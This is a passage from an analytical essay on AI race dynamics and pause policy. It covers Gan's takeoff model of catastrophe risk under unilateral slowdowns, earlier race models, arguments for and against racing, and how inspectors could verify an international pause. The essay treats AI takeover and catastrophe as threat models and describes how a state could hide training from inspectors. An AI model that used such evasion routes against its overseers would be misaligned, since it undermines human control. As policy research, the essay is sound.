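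In a full-speed takeoff, the hazard rises from 0.0047 a month at the start to about 1.2 a month at the end. Without any safety knowledge, the two sources of danger would each contribute 2.82 a month by then, but safety knowledge, *S*, is 1.55, which lowers the total to 5.64 × e^(−1.55), or about 1.2. If the hazard stayed at that level, the chance of a catastrophe within a month would be 70 percent. Over all 18 months the hazard adds up to 1.39, so the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−1.39), or 75 percent. Three-quarters of the total hazard falls in the last three months.

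These figures are scenario assumptions, not estimates. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project and chooses the 0.086 to match another judgment by that group. A companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), cites much lower figures from others. One group of forecasters put the chance of an AI takeover by 2100 at 25 percent, and surveys of AI researchers report medians of 5 to 10 percent. Nobody has measured how much safety research reduces this kind of hazard.

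### The follower

The follower makes progress through its own research and through diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leader:

follower's speed = own research + 0.106 × (*F* − *F*ᵦ)

Diffusion closes 10.6 percent of the gap between the leader's capability and the follower's capability, *F*ᵦ, each month. It stops if the follower overtakes the leader. Gan also assumes that the follower accumulates safety knowledge half as fast as the leader does at full speed.

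The follower starts six months behind and needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. Both figures come from the AI Futures Project, and together they imply that the follower initially gets 81 percent of its progress from diffusion.

Catching up takes longer than six months because the follower has less to copy as it gets closer. In a simplified version with constant speeds, the catch-up time is

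*T* = ln(1 + *u*) / δ

where δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month and *u* is the initial ratio of diffusion to own research. If δ is 13.2 percent and *u* is 3.9, the follower needs 12 months to make up a six-month lead. The implied share of diffusion is sensitive to the assumed lead. With the same 12-month catch-up time, it is 94 percent for a four-month lead and 58 percent for an eight-month one.

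A leader that slows down without stopping can stay ahead indefinitely if it advances at least as fast as the follower's own research. At equal capability, that research runs at 13.1 percent of the leader's full speed. Because speed scales with the square root of computing power, the leader can match it by devoting only 0.5 × 0.131², or about 0.86 percent, of its computing power to capability research.

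### What happens when only the leader slows down

Under a monthly risk ceiling, the leader slows down just enough to keep its hazard at a fixed level and puts the freed computing power into safety research. Under a research lag, its researchers use an older model instead of the newest one. Without a follower, the ceiling would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 65 percent, and the lag would lower it to 68 percent. With the follower racing, either rule raises the global probability above the 80 percent Gan calculates for a race without limits.

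| Leader's policy | Global probability if the first arrival ends the danger | From the leader's AI | From the follower's AI | Global probability if both countries finish the takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-speed race | 80% | 67 | 13 | 99% |
| Monthly risk ceiling | 97% | 49 | 47 | 99% |
| Research lag | 87% | 51 | 36 | 97% |
| 25% of computing for safety, taken from customers | 57% | 41 | 16 | 99% |
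| 5% for capability research, 25% for safety | 41% | 11 | 31 | 86% |
| 0.85% for capability research, 25% for safety | 67% | 4 | 64 | 67% |
| 12-month pause, all computing for customers | 71% | 53 | 18 | 96% |
| 12-month pause with safety research | 29% | 19 | 10 | 94% |

The third and fourth columns break down the second column, in percentage points, with some rounding. Under the ceiling, *H*(reached) falls from 67 to 49, but *H*(unreached) rises from 13 to 47.

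The harm comes from slowing the leader late in the takeoff, when both countries' models are already dangerous. The follower doesn't overtake the leader under either the ceiling or the lag. At full speed, the leader would reach the ceiling used in the companion paper at about month 13. It slows down from then on, while the follower keeps copying and draws close to it with much less safety knowledge. If the leader keeps its usual safety effort, the follower's AI is 2.2 times as dangerous as the leader's at the same capability and speed at month 18, and 3.6 times as dangerous by month 30.

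Delay early in the takeoff works better because the knowledge it produces protects everything that comes later, and the model in use meanwhile is still weak. Gan calculates the value of a month's pause, leaving the follower out, as the hazard that the new knowledge will remove minus the hazard of waiting. At the start this is

0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002 = 0.117

or about 8 percent of the total hazard. The value falls as the takeoff proceeds, and after month 15.9 a pause increases the danger.

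A 12-month pause at the start, with the freed computing power going to safety research, has the lowest global risk in the table, at 29 percent. But it lets the follower catch up, so the leader has no lead time left. Limiting capability research to 5 percent and raising safety research to 25 percent leaves a higher risk, 41 percent, but a leader that stops always has at least four months before the follower catches up. Cutting capability research further, to 0.85 percent, raises the risk to 67 percent because the takeoff lasts so long that the follower's AI causes most of the danger.

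The model also illustrates the theorem of the second best. If the leader's companies could coordinate and had no foreign rival, they would devote 0.06 percent of their computing power to capability research, and the probability of catastrophe would be 6 percent. But if they chose that share while the follower raced, the follower would overtake the leader after about 14 months. With a racing follower and safety research held at 5 percent, the best constant share for capability research is 2.5 percent, about 40 times as high, and the global probability of catastrophe is 57 percent.

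These rankings depend heavily on what happens when one country finishes. The main results assume that the first arrival ends the danger from both countries, perhaps because the winner uses its AI to intervene. This assumption favours speed, because a leader that finishes sooner also shortens the danger from the follower. In the last column, the follower continues until it finishes too. The ceiling then makes almost no difference, and the lag slightly lowers the risk. But the 12-month pause also achieves little, with a risk of 94 percent compared with 99 percent for the race.

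If the follower remains dangerous, sharing safety research may be the most useful thing the leader can do. In one case, the leader devotes 7.7 percent of its computing power to capability research and 25 percent to safety, and the global risk is 90 percent. If the follower adopts half of the leader's safety progress, the global risk falls to 35 percent.

Slowing down also helps only if the extra time produces useful safety knowledge. Gan finds that if safety research achieved nothing, a lag would raise the probability of catastrophe by 16.8 percentage points even without a rival, because the leader would spend longer with dangerous models. A limit on capability research would raise it by 5.4 points.

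This uncertainty also makes it hard to promise both a low hazard and a short delay. To meet Gan's hazard ceiling, safety research must reduce the final model's hazard 57-fold, or by 5.8 halvings. If all computing power goes to safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the full reduction takes about 17 months. If the leader can accept a delay of up to a year, the takeoff can last at most 30 months. If safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can meet both the hazard ceiling and the delay limit.

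### Earlier race models

Gan's follower does not react to the leader, whereas in most earlier models both sides choose how much risk to take. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random ability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its ability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with a probability equal to the team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster.

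A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between teams. If nobody knows anyone's ability, including their own, each of *n* teams chooses

safety = μ / (*e* × *n*)

up to a maximum of 1. More rivals or more enmity therefore mean less safety. If μ is 2, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's ability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows every team's |
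|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Information about teams' capabilities increases the danger here because a team that knows a rival is close behind has much more reason to neglect safety than one that knows nothing about any team's capabilities.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, show that this result depends on the assumption that the highest score always wins. They add luck. In their model, the chance that country 1 beats country 2 is

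e^(*ma*) / [e^(*ma*) + e^(*mb*)]

where *a* and *b* are the countries' scores and *m* is the decisiveness of the race. With a lead of 0.1, country 1 wins 52 percent of the time if *m* is 1, 73 percent if it is 10, and more than 99 percent if it is 50. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small sacrifice of safety then buys a much better chance of winning.

When luck matters enough, a race is safer if both countries' abilities are public than if each country knows only its own. A country that learns it is far behind may give up, and closely matched countries gain less from cutting corners. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, public knowledge is more dangerous only when *m*, which rises as luck matters less, is above 6. Requiring developers to disclose what their models can do could therefore make an international race safer or more dangerous, depending on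 how much a small lead improves a country's chance of winning.

They illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. Soviet leaders exaggerated their arsenal, and the US Air Force believed they were far ahead. The United States rushed to build missiles, and by 1961 it had 40 while the Soviet Union had 4. The case is one of four they chose to illustrate the model, so it does not test the model. But it shows that a country can race hard against a rival that is actually behind. Officials who cite a foreign programme that outsiders cannot inspect could be making the same mistake.

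Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that a race is more dangerous if the loser's carelessness can cause a disaster too, because each country then has less control over the outcome and less reason to take precautions. Gan's follower creates this danger even though it never finishes first.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that if the winner gains a large enough advantage, the fear of coming second can make rivals race no matter how bad the shared catastrophe would be. A country that expects its rival to cause the catastrophe anyway gains little protection by holding back.

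A rival might also slow down in response to restraint, which would make Gan's forecasts for one-sided limits too pessimistic. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) considers three companies in one country that race and react to one another. If one slows to the pace that would be best for the group, the others slow only partway, so the group gets only part of the benefit of a common rule. Gan warns that this response depends on how the prize is divided. Governments also might not respond as companies do.

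### The case against the race argument

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the law professor Gilad Abiri accepts national security as the goal but argues that giving up safety rules would achieve it only if technological leads lasted, rules slowed developers substantially, and an unregulated lead made the country safer. He rejects all three assumptions.

The performance gap between American and Chinese systems reportedly shrank from 9 to 2 percent in 13 months. If rivals catch up that quickly, a country that drops its safety rules gives up lasting protection for a few months' advantage. Gan's model supports part of this argument. In it, a follower that gets most of its progress from the leader speeds up and slows down with the leader, so the leader gains less ground by racing, and loses less by holding back, than it might seem.

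A short lead over a rival limits how long a country can pause. Abiri's evidence better supports the claim that the United States should keep its precautions than the claim that it can stop.

On the second assumption, Abiri argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty and can attract investment. He cites a review of environmental regulation that found generally small effects on competitiveness. His argument is a good defence of disclosure laws like California's SB 53, but a much weaker defence of a ban or a compute limit, because those rules are meant to slow development.

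His third and strongest argument is that deregulation gives adversaries better tools for propaganda, gives more people access to the means to make biological weapons, and encourages countries to deploy AI they cannot control. A country can therefore be less secure leading with unsafe AI than coming second with safer AI. But this argument also requires the rival's AI to be reasonably safe, which a domestic rule cannot ensure.

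In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing increases the risks to the country that races, may bring smaller benefits than its supporters think, and makes the rival more likely to race. They therefore challenge the claim that racing serves a country's own interests. Supporters of racing treat the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither raced.

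Under the favourable assumption that the first arrival ends the danger, Gan's figures also show that a country can greatly reduce risk by pausing temporarily, even if its rival does not. With an 18-month takeoff, a one-sided pause of 12 months with safety research cuts the global probability of catastrophe from 80 to 29 percent without letting the follower overtake. If the takeoff lasts 36 months, the best one-sided pause starts at about month 15 and cuts the probability from 87 to 49 percent.

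### How much room the American lead leaves

Dario Amodei accepts part of this reasoning. He thinks the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions, and he wants to slow capability gains to allow more time for safety work. But Zvi Mowshowitz, who supports much stronger limits, reports in his newsletter thezvi that Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might develop advanced AI first.

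Amodei also stresses AI's potential benefits and believes developers can build it safely. He promises that Anthropic would stop building it if it could no longer do so safely.

Mowshowitz replies that the objection about authoritarian states seems to apply only if the United States or Anthropic pauses and China does not. He also thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei suggests, especially because catching up with the leader is easier than pushing the frontier much further. He finds no explanation of why Amodei believes Anthropic can build such systems safely, or of how the company would recognise that it could not and stop.

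In Gan's scenario, pushing the frontier is much harder for the follower than catching up. Suppose the leader stops at the start of the takeoff and waits three years. The follower overtakes it after a year, but then has nobody to copy. When the leader restarts, it has 64 times as much computing power as before and still finishes first, at about month 40. Losing the lead temporarily could still be disastrous if the follower used its advantage. The leader would also go through the whole takeoff in under four months, which leaves little time for testing.

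The result also assumes a very weak follower. At equal capability, the follower's own research is only as productive as the leader's would be with 1.7 percent of the leader's computing power. A rival that had better chips or wasted less of its computing power could keep advancing after overtaking the leader.

Chip controls are meant to keep a foreign rival from getting ahead. In 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek came close to American models on some measures at lower cost. Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that this made the controls even more important, because they help democracies stay ahead. He now backs three more chip measures in Congress, known as Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. Mowshowitz supports them too, from what he knows of them, but he objects to Amodei's "aggressively adversarial framing" in *On The Adolescence of Technology*.

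Gan estimates how much time such measures could provide. In each case below, the leader pauses for as long as it can without losing its lead and uses the freed computing power for safety research.

| Change to the follower | Time it needs to catch a stopped leader | Global probability of catastrophe after the longest safe pause |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | 29% |
| Growth of its research capacity halved | 13.3 months | 24% |
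| Its own research slowed by 25% | 13.5 months | 24% |
| Diffusion halved | 14.9 months | 18% |

Chip controls correspond roughly to the second and third rows, and better protection of research secrets to the last. The follower's own research supplies only a fifth of its initial progress, but slowing it still matters because the follower needs it to close the last part of the gap. In the simplified version, a 10 percent cut in either own research or diffusion adds about 0.6 months. Gan does not model the policies' costs, so the table does not show which is the better value. Halving the spread of ideas may be far harder than slowing the supply of chips.

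Protecting secrets can also conflict with slowing the race at home. In the model of three competing companies, Gan finds that they would slow to the pace of a common rule if each published its capability research at once, because none could then get ahead. But publishing the research would also let foreign researchers read it.

A wider lead over a rival may not always make the world safer. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, examines when a country will use a risky technology before it knows how to make it safe. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the paper finds that a wider lead lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. A country that fears defeat may gamble on an unsafe system because it has little left to lose. If that is right, chip controls work better alongside diplomacy that makes second place tolerable, which lends some practical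 support to Mowshowitz's complaint about framing.

Even in the most favourable row of the table, the leader can stop for only about 15 months before the follower catches up. A pause by both countries, which Gan analyses as a game, would not have that limit. Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if everyone who mattered took part.

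## International pauses with imperfect inspection

If the United States and China both stopped advancing their AI, neither would gain on the other. But each would need evidence that its rival had stopped, and most of that evidence would have to come from inspectors, instruments, employees or spies.

### What inspectors could check

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets out how one government could check another's large-scale AI projects, defined as those using thousands of advanced chips for several months. Inspectors would have to establish whether the developer did the work it declared, whether that work obeyed the rules, whether the declared data centres did anything else, and whether the country has data centres it did not declare.

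A government that wants to cheat will choose the method inspectors are least likely to detect. If inspectors would catch 90 percent of false declarations but only 20 percent of hidden data centres, the government will build a hidden data centre and face a 20 percent chance of being caught.

Baker and colleagues identify six "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle answer all four questions on its own.

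| Layer | What it could detect | What it could miss | Readiness in July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | Any banned computation, from records that the chips sign | Work on chips whose security the owner has broken | Early versions exist, but skilled attackers can probably defeat them |
| Taps on the cables between chips | Data traffic that does not fit the declared work | Encrypted traffic, and traffic the taps do not reach | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
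| Power meters and other sensors | Chips that use more power or time than the declared work needs | Undeclared work small enough to hide in measurement error | Several technical problems remain unsolved |
| Whistleblower programmes | Violations that employees know about and report | Projects run by a few loyal people | Could start soon |
| Interviews with staff | Accounts that contradict one another | Staff who lie well | Could start soon |
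| National intelligence | Violations that spies, hackers or intercepted messages reveal | Well-guarded projects | Already exists, but other countries can't easily confirm the findings |

The chips themselves would give inspectors the clearest view. A feature called secure boot restricts a chip to approved system software, which could log its activity. But researchers have repeatedly broken such features. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and its competitor AMD's versions of this technology. Manufacturers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after a chip leaves the factory, and replacing 4 million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

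Separate devices avoid some of these problems because engineers can add them to existing chips and design them purely for security. Inspectors could rerun random parts of a declared training run on computers they trust, then use power readings to check whether the declared work accounts for everything the chips did. But the readings are imprecise, so this works best if a small amount of undeclared computing does not matter much.

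The methods that rely on people need no new technology. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 to its Gemini models, so a secret project of that size would have many potential informants. But a government could use a small, closely watched team, and the number of people it needs will fall as AI takes over more of the research.

If each layer has a 30 percent chance of exposing a violation and the layers fail independently, all six together would expose it 88 percent of the time, and the three that rely on people would expose it 66 percent of the time. The true figure for those three is probably lower, because the same small, loyal team could defeat all of them.

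Baker and colleagues conclude that states could eventually verify compliance with confidence, but that without substantial research progress, cheats could probably get around the technical layers. Small projects are also largely outside the scheme. A project with 2,000 chips is near the lower end of what these checks are meant to catch, and by the earlier calculation it would take about five months to reach the 10^25 operations at which the Sanders–Casar pause would apply.

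### Inspection and secrecy

Governments may refuse inspections that would detect violations. The political scientists Coe and Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that monitoring is the main obstacle to arms control. Monitoring must reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that a rival can use the information against it. If no level of access meets both conditions, the states keep arming even though both would gain from an agreement.

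*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), an earlier paper by Baker, reports that states feared industrial espionage by inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, and that Japan pushed for especially strict secrecy rules. AI inspections carry a greater risk than nuclear ones because a trained model, unlike a missile, is a file that someone could copy. Better instruments may not help, since information used to check an agreement can also provide a military advantage, as *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) points out.

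Baker and colleagues propose inspecting a country's AI models and data in a room that both it and the inspecting country help secure. The inspecting country supplies and secures the computers inside, so it can trust the results. The inspected country controls the room and everything that leaves it, including radio signals, and lets out little more than a "pass" or "fail". Such facilities still have to be built and tested against determined attackers.

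Whether a total ban is easier to check than a limit depends on what is banned. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, study how civilian uses of a technology affect arms control. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, takes two points from their work: inspectors need more access when military and civilian uses look alike, and access exposes more secrets when the technology is part of many other activities. Both conditions hold for AI, so Katzke and Futerman expect arms control for AI in general to fail, but they think control of superintelligence could succeed even if inspection reveals somewhat too much or too little.

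A ban on all large AI data centres would be the easiest to check, because the building itself would be the violation and nobody would have to inspect a model. It would also stop every hospital and company from using the services those data centres provide, so *H*(withheld) would be very large. A ban on large training runs would let data centres keep serving customers, but inspectors would have to distinguish training from serving customers, and power use gives only a rough indication of which is happening. A limit on what models can do would require inspectors to test the models, which are the developer's most valuable secret.

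Inspectors would have to treat a ban on superintelligence as a limit on how capable AI systems may be, unless negotiators banned large training runs instead. Hidden data centres are a problem under either rule.

### Gan's agreement game

Gan asks how much monitoring a pause needs and whether both countries would pay for it. He models the pause as a game between the same leader and follower as in his takeoff model. At a single review date, each country chooses whether to pause or advance its AI.

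Each of two countries values survival at 1 and full control over the future at another 4. They split control equally if both pause or both advance, but if only one advances, it gets all the control. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. Advancing lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2. These figures give the following payoffs.

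| A country's choice | If its rival pauses | If its rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5 | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6 |
| Advance | 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2 | 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.0 |

Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing no matter what the other does, so both end up with 1.0 instead of 2.5. Monitoring can change this if a country that discovers the other's secret advance would restart its own programme. It would restart, because racing gives it 1.0 and waiting gives it only 0.6.

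Let *m* be the average number of times a month that monitoring would expose a secret advance, and *w* the response window, the time a country has to react after its rival secretly breaks the agreement. The chance of exposure within the window is 1 − e^(−*mw*). A country that cheats gets 1.0 if its rival finds out in time and 3.2 if not, so it complies as long as

2.5 ≥ [1 − e^(−*mw*)] × 1.0 + e^(−*mw*) × 3.2

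which means

*m* ≥ 0.383 / *w*

Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27*m*. Cooperation is worth 2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5 more than a race, so neither country will accept an *m* above 1.5/27, or about 0.056. Both conditions can hold only if the response window is at least 0.383/(1.5/27), or about 6.9 months.

At the start of the pause, the window is 12 months, the time the follower needs to catch a leader that has stopped. An *m* of 0.032 is then enough to deter a government that weighs the odds as the game assumes, at a cost of 0.86. But this level of monitoring would expose only 32 percent of secret advances in time, so a government that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. To reduce that to 10 percent, each country would have to spend about 5.2 on monitoring, more than three times what cooperation is worth to it.

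The window then shrinks even if both countries comply. Their models stay as they were, but their computing power keeps doubling every six months, so a secret programme that starts later runs on more chips and catches up faster. The follower would need 8.6 months to catch up after a year of the pause and 5.7 months after two years. The window falls below 6.9 months 18.9 months into the pause, and after that adequate monitoring costs more than cooperation is worth.

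| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research, and inspectors verify it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never starts |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower is still six months behind but has the leader's computing power | Never starts |

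Matched safety research helps because it makes the pause less dangerous. Gan lowers the chance of catastrophe from 10 to 6.8 percent while both sides pause, which makes cheating less tempting and monitoring more worthwhile. After month 31.8 of the 36-month pause, a cheat could no longer catch up before the scheduled end, so that month does not mark a breakdown.

The dates depend on payoffs that Gan chose for illustration. When he instead uses the risks from his takeoff model, a race is so dangerous that the leader would rather let a cheater win than restart the race. Its threat to restart becomes credible only after six months of safety research, and cooperation holds only from month 6.1 to 10.4. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, the threat is credible immediately, but cooperation is worth so much less that the agreement lasts only until month 0.1.

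Gan also assumes that losing the lead during the pause is decisive. In his takeoff model, however, a leader that stops for three years still finishes first. If finishing first were all that mattered, the follower would gain nothing by cheating during the pause.

Other omissions make agreement look easier than it is. The monitoring cost includes money and staff but not the secrets that inspectors might expose. If governments considered that loss as serious as the other costs combined, the monitoring cost would effectively double, and they would not sign. All findings in the game are also true and public. In practice, a false alarm could restart the race even if both countries had complied.

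### When self-interest favours a pause

Gan assumes that each country would want to cheat if it could get away with it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) shows that this temptation disappears if losing control of superintelligence would be bad enough, because an uncontrolled system, unlike a missile, threatens the country that built it as much as its rival.

The model has two countries, each of which races or pauses. If the winner's system is safe, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. A catastrophe harms each country by *C*. The winner's system is safe with probability *s*, which is 0.85 for a country that races and 1 for one that pauses. Racing improves a country's chance of winning by an amount that depends on σ, the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence.

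Let *P* be the rival's chance of winning if both countries make the same choice, and let *B* = (1 − *s*)/σ. If the rival pauses, a country prefers to pause as long as

*C* ≥ [*W* / (1 − *s*)] × (1 − e^(−*B*)) × *P* − 1

If the rival races, it prefers to pause only if

*C* ≥ [*sW* / (1 − *s*)] × (e^(*B*) − 1) × *P* − 1

The formulas give these thresholds for *C*, with a lead measured on the same scale as σ.

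| Case | Pauses if its rival pauses | Pauses even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Equal countries, *W* = 1, σ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Same, with more uncertainty (σ = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Same as the first case, with a smaller prize (*W* = 0.7) | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| A leader that is 0.1 ahead, *W* = 1, σ = 0.1 | 0.4 | 4.3 |
| Its follower | 2.8 | 13.4 |

In the first case, both countries race if a catastrophe is less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. If it is more than 8.9 times as bad, each country pauses whatever the other does. In between, each wants to do what the other does, so the outcome depends on trust. The follower is harder to persuade to pause than the leader because racing gives it a way to win. If the lead were 0.2 and *C* were 2, the leader would pause and the follower would race.

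Roussel and colleagues leave inspection out of their model and acknowledge that a lack of verification could prevent a moratorium. Their results still indicate that inspection is unnecessary if *C* is very high. In the middle range, neither country wants to cheat if the other has stopped, so inspectors only have to reassure each country that the other has done so. At lower values, inspectors must deter cheating, as in Gan's game.

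Gan's payoffs would move into the middle range if the chance of catastrophe when one country advances were above 34 percent instead of 20 percent. A country would then get less from advancing against a paused rival than the 2.5 it gets from cooperating. The two papers therefore differ mainly on how dangerous governments believe a secret advance would be to themselves.

In the model, a country that pauses can still win, and its system is then perfectly safe. This assumption favours pausing, because it makes a "pause" equivalent to slower development with no risk. Nobody knows whether a pause of any length would make a system perfectly safe.

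Roussel and colleagues cite public letters, polls and the creation of AI safety institutes since 2023 as evidence that governments are coming to see the danger as greater. Two of the researchers work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban. The letters, polls and institutes show growing concern, but not how leaders weigh a catastrophe against winning the race. In *The Selfish Moratorium*, a plain-language account of the paper, KU Leuven's Chair Ethics and AI concedes that current investment suggests the major powers still expect more benefit than harm from racing.

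### The 2023 pause debate

Many of the objections to a pause had already come up in a 2023 online debate, which Scott Alexander surveyed in *Pause For Thought*. All the participants considered AI dangerous but disagreed about whether a pause was possible and whether it would help.

Nora Belrose argued that a pause would weaken research on alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. Researchers learn by experimenting on advanced models, and in her view the theoretical work done before such models existed led the field into dead ends. Daniel Filan replied that some of the early theory had been right. The few alignment researchers Alexander asked said they still had plenty to learn from GPT-4, the leading model at the time. A pause today would leave researchers with far more capable models to study, so Belrose's objection is weaker now. They would still run out of useful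 experiments eventually. Gan assumes they never would, which makes long pauses look better.

Belrose and Matthew Barnett both worried about overhang, unused capacity that builds up during a pause and allows a fast advance afterwards. In Gan's takeoff model, for example, a leader that restarts after three years finishes in under four months instead of 18.

A treaty can cap computing power as well as training. Baker and colleagues describe limits on making and acquiring AI hardware as a costly way to gain time. In Gan's game, the response window shrinks only because computing power grows, so a cap would keep it from shrinking. Even without a cap, companies might buy fewer chips if they could not use them for training. Governments could also raise the permitted size of training runs in steps when the pause ends.

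These replies do not completely remove the overhang. Researchers would keep finding more efficient training methods, which are harder to count than chips. A cap on chips would also reduce the computing available for every other use. The overhang objection is strongest against a pause that restricts only training and ends for everyone on a fixed date.

Belrose also predicted that development would go underground or abroad. Illegal laboratories would rent computers in other countries, the least careful researchers would join foreign laboratories, perhaps remotely, and governments outside the pause would try to get ahead. Most of these predictions describe a pause that leaves out important countries or that nobody enforces. They are good reasons not to sign such a treaty, but they do not show that a treaty covering the main chip owners and tracking their chips would do harm.

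Governments cannot know in advance which kind of pause they will get. Suppose a successful pause lowers the chance of catastrophe by *a* and a failed one raises it by *b*. The attempt is worthwhile if the chance of success is above

*b* / (*a* + *b*)

In Gan's takeoff model, if the first country to finish ends the danger, a race has an 80 percent chance of catastrophe and a 36-month pause by both countries has a 2.3 percent chance. If a failed pause were as dangerous as the worst one-sided rule in the model, at 97 percent, attempting a pause would be safer than racing only if it had more than an 18 percent chance of success. If a successful pause lowered the risk by only 10 points, to 70 percent, that threshold would rise to 63 percent.

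Alexander points out that governments can start negotiations without accepting that gamble. They can refuse to sign unless enough other countries join, so it makes sense to ask China even if they expect it to refuse. This condition keeps a country from committing to a pause that too few others join, but it doesn't protect the country from a partner that signs and then cheats.

Barnett feared that an AI pause might never end. The ban on above-ground nuclear tests began as a temporary moratorium and became permanent, and strict regulation nearly stopped the construction of American nuclear plants for decades. Governments would become more afraid to lift an AI pause as the overhang grew, and they would need increasingly harsh controls to maintain it as computers improved.

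David Manheim, who favours strict regulation of AI, doubted that governments would keep a restriction once they agreed it no longer served a purpose, but Barnett persuaded him that a naive fixed-term pause was more plausible than he had thought. Alexander considered a world dictatorship unlikely, because treaties usually fail when countries don't sign them or when they don't work, and voters would not tolerate controls on their own laptops. He was less willing to rule out ordinary regulation delaying AI for decades, since California had nearly stopped housebuilding without a police state. Barnett answered that housing rules can have exceptions, but an AI ban could fail if a single country kept training AI.

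In Gan's game, voluntary agreements tend to end too early. Baker and colleagues similarly doubt that anyone could prevent a given use of AI indefinitely as computing improves. But governments could still keep a pause in place too long for political reasons. A treaty that expired unless its members renewed it could reduce this danger, although with a fixed end date, developers would also know when to prepare for a sudden restart.

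Alexander's survey describes a proposal for a "surgical" pause, which the leader would begin just before AI becomes dangerous and end just before its rival catches up. If the leader were two years ahead, it could pause for almost two years without any treaty. But perhaps nobody will know when AI is about to become dangerous or how large the lead is.

In the main version of Gan's takeoff model, by contrast, a pause works best at the start. But the model assumes that safety research is equally productive at every stage. If researchers learn much more from advanced AI systems, as supporters of the surgical pause believe, waiting makes more sense. A pause that uses up the whole lead also leaves no time to respond to bad news.

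### The case for an international ban

Miotti, whose organisation is behind the British bill, wants a permanent international rule instead of a pause. In an article for Persuasion, he argues that nobody knows how to control an AI much more capable than people, and that research on control is falling further behind. Even if one company found a solution, another company or country could build an unsafe system first. He thinks every government has a reason to support a ban, because none would benefit from a technology that could overpower its own security forces.

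He also argues that governments could enforce an international pause. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the most advanced chips, using machines from ASML and designs mostly from the American firm Nvidia. Large AI data centres use as much power as small cities, and the Federation of American Scientists has used freely available satellite images to follow the construction of one in the United Arab Emirates. Members of the agreement would check one another and use export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence to respond to countries outside it.

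This evidence supports the claim that governments could find most large data centres, but not that they could tell what a data centre is training. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images only as a supplement to their six layers, because a government could disguise a data centre or spread the work over many small ones. Miotti's ban would therefore need a substitute that inspectors can check, such as a limit on training compute, together with some of the intrusive methods described above.

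Miotti compares the ban to nuclear non-proliferation, which many people also thought impossible, and notes that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. But non-proliferation succeeded even though several countries built the bomb, because their number stayed small and their weapons went unused. A ban on superintelligence might fail completely the first time somebody broke it. War on the Rocks adds that some nuclear agreements depended on each side accepting that the other could destroy it. A country that expects AI to give it a lasting monopoly may see no similar reason to hold back.

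A reply to Miotti, also in Persuasion, argues that a ban could block AI that protects people, since a system able to design a deadly virus might also design vaccines against it. This is a serious objection to a broad ban on advanced AI, but a weaker one to Miotti's, which would leave room for specialised medical systems. The reply also predicts that self-improvement will level off, as most processes do. That may be right, but it could level off well above human ability.

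Miotti warns that the time for an agreement is limited, because within a few years better algorithms and chips could make dangerous projects too small to monitor. Baker and colleagues also expect violations to become easier, and in Gan's game, growing computing power can make adequate monitoring unaffordable. If negotiations took ten years, as they easily could, the agreement might take effect after inspectors could no longer enforce it.

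## Rules designed for imperfect verification

Legislators can write rules that reduce harm even when tests are inaccurate and inspectors miss violations, so they don't have to choose between a ban nobody can enforce and no rule at all. Some of these rules give testers and inspectors more time and access. Others reduce what developers gain by cheating, or limit the damage a dangerous model can do before someone notices.

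### Evaluators inside the company

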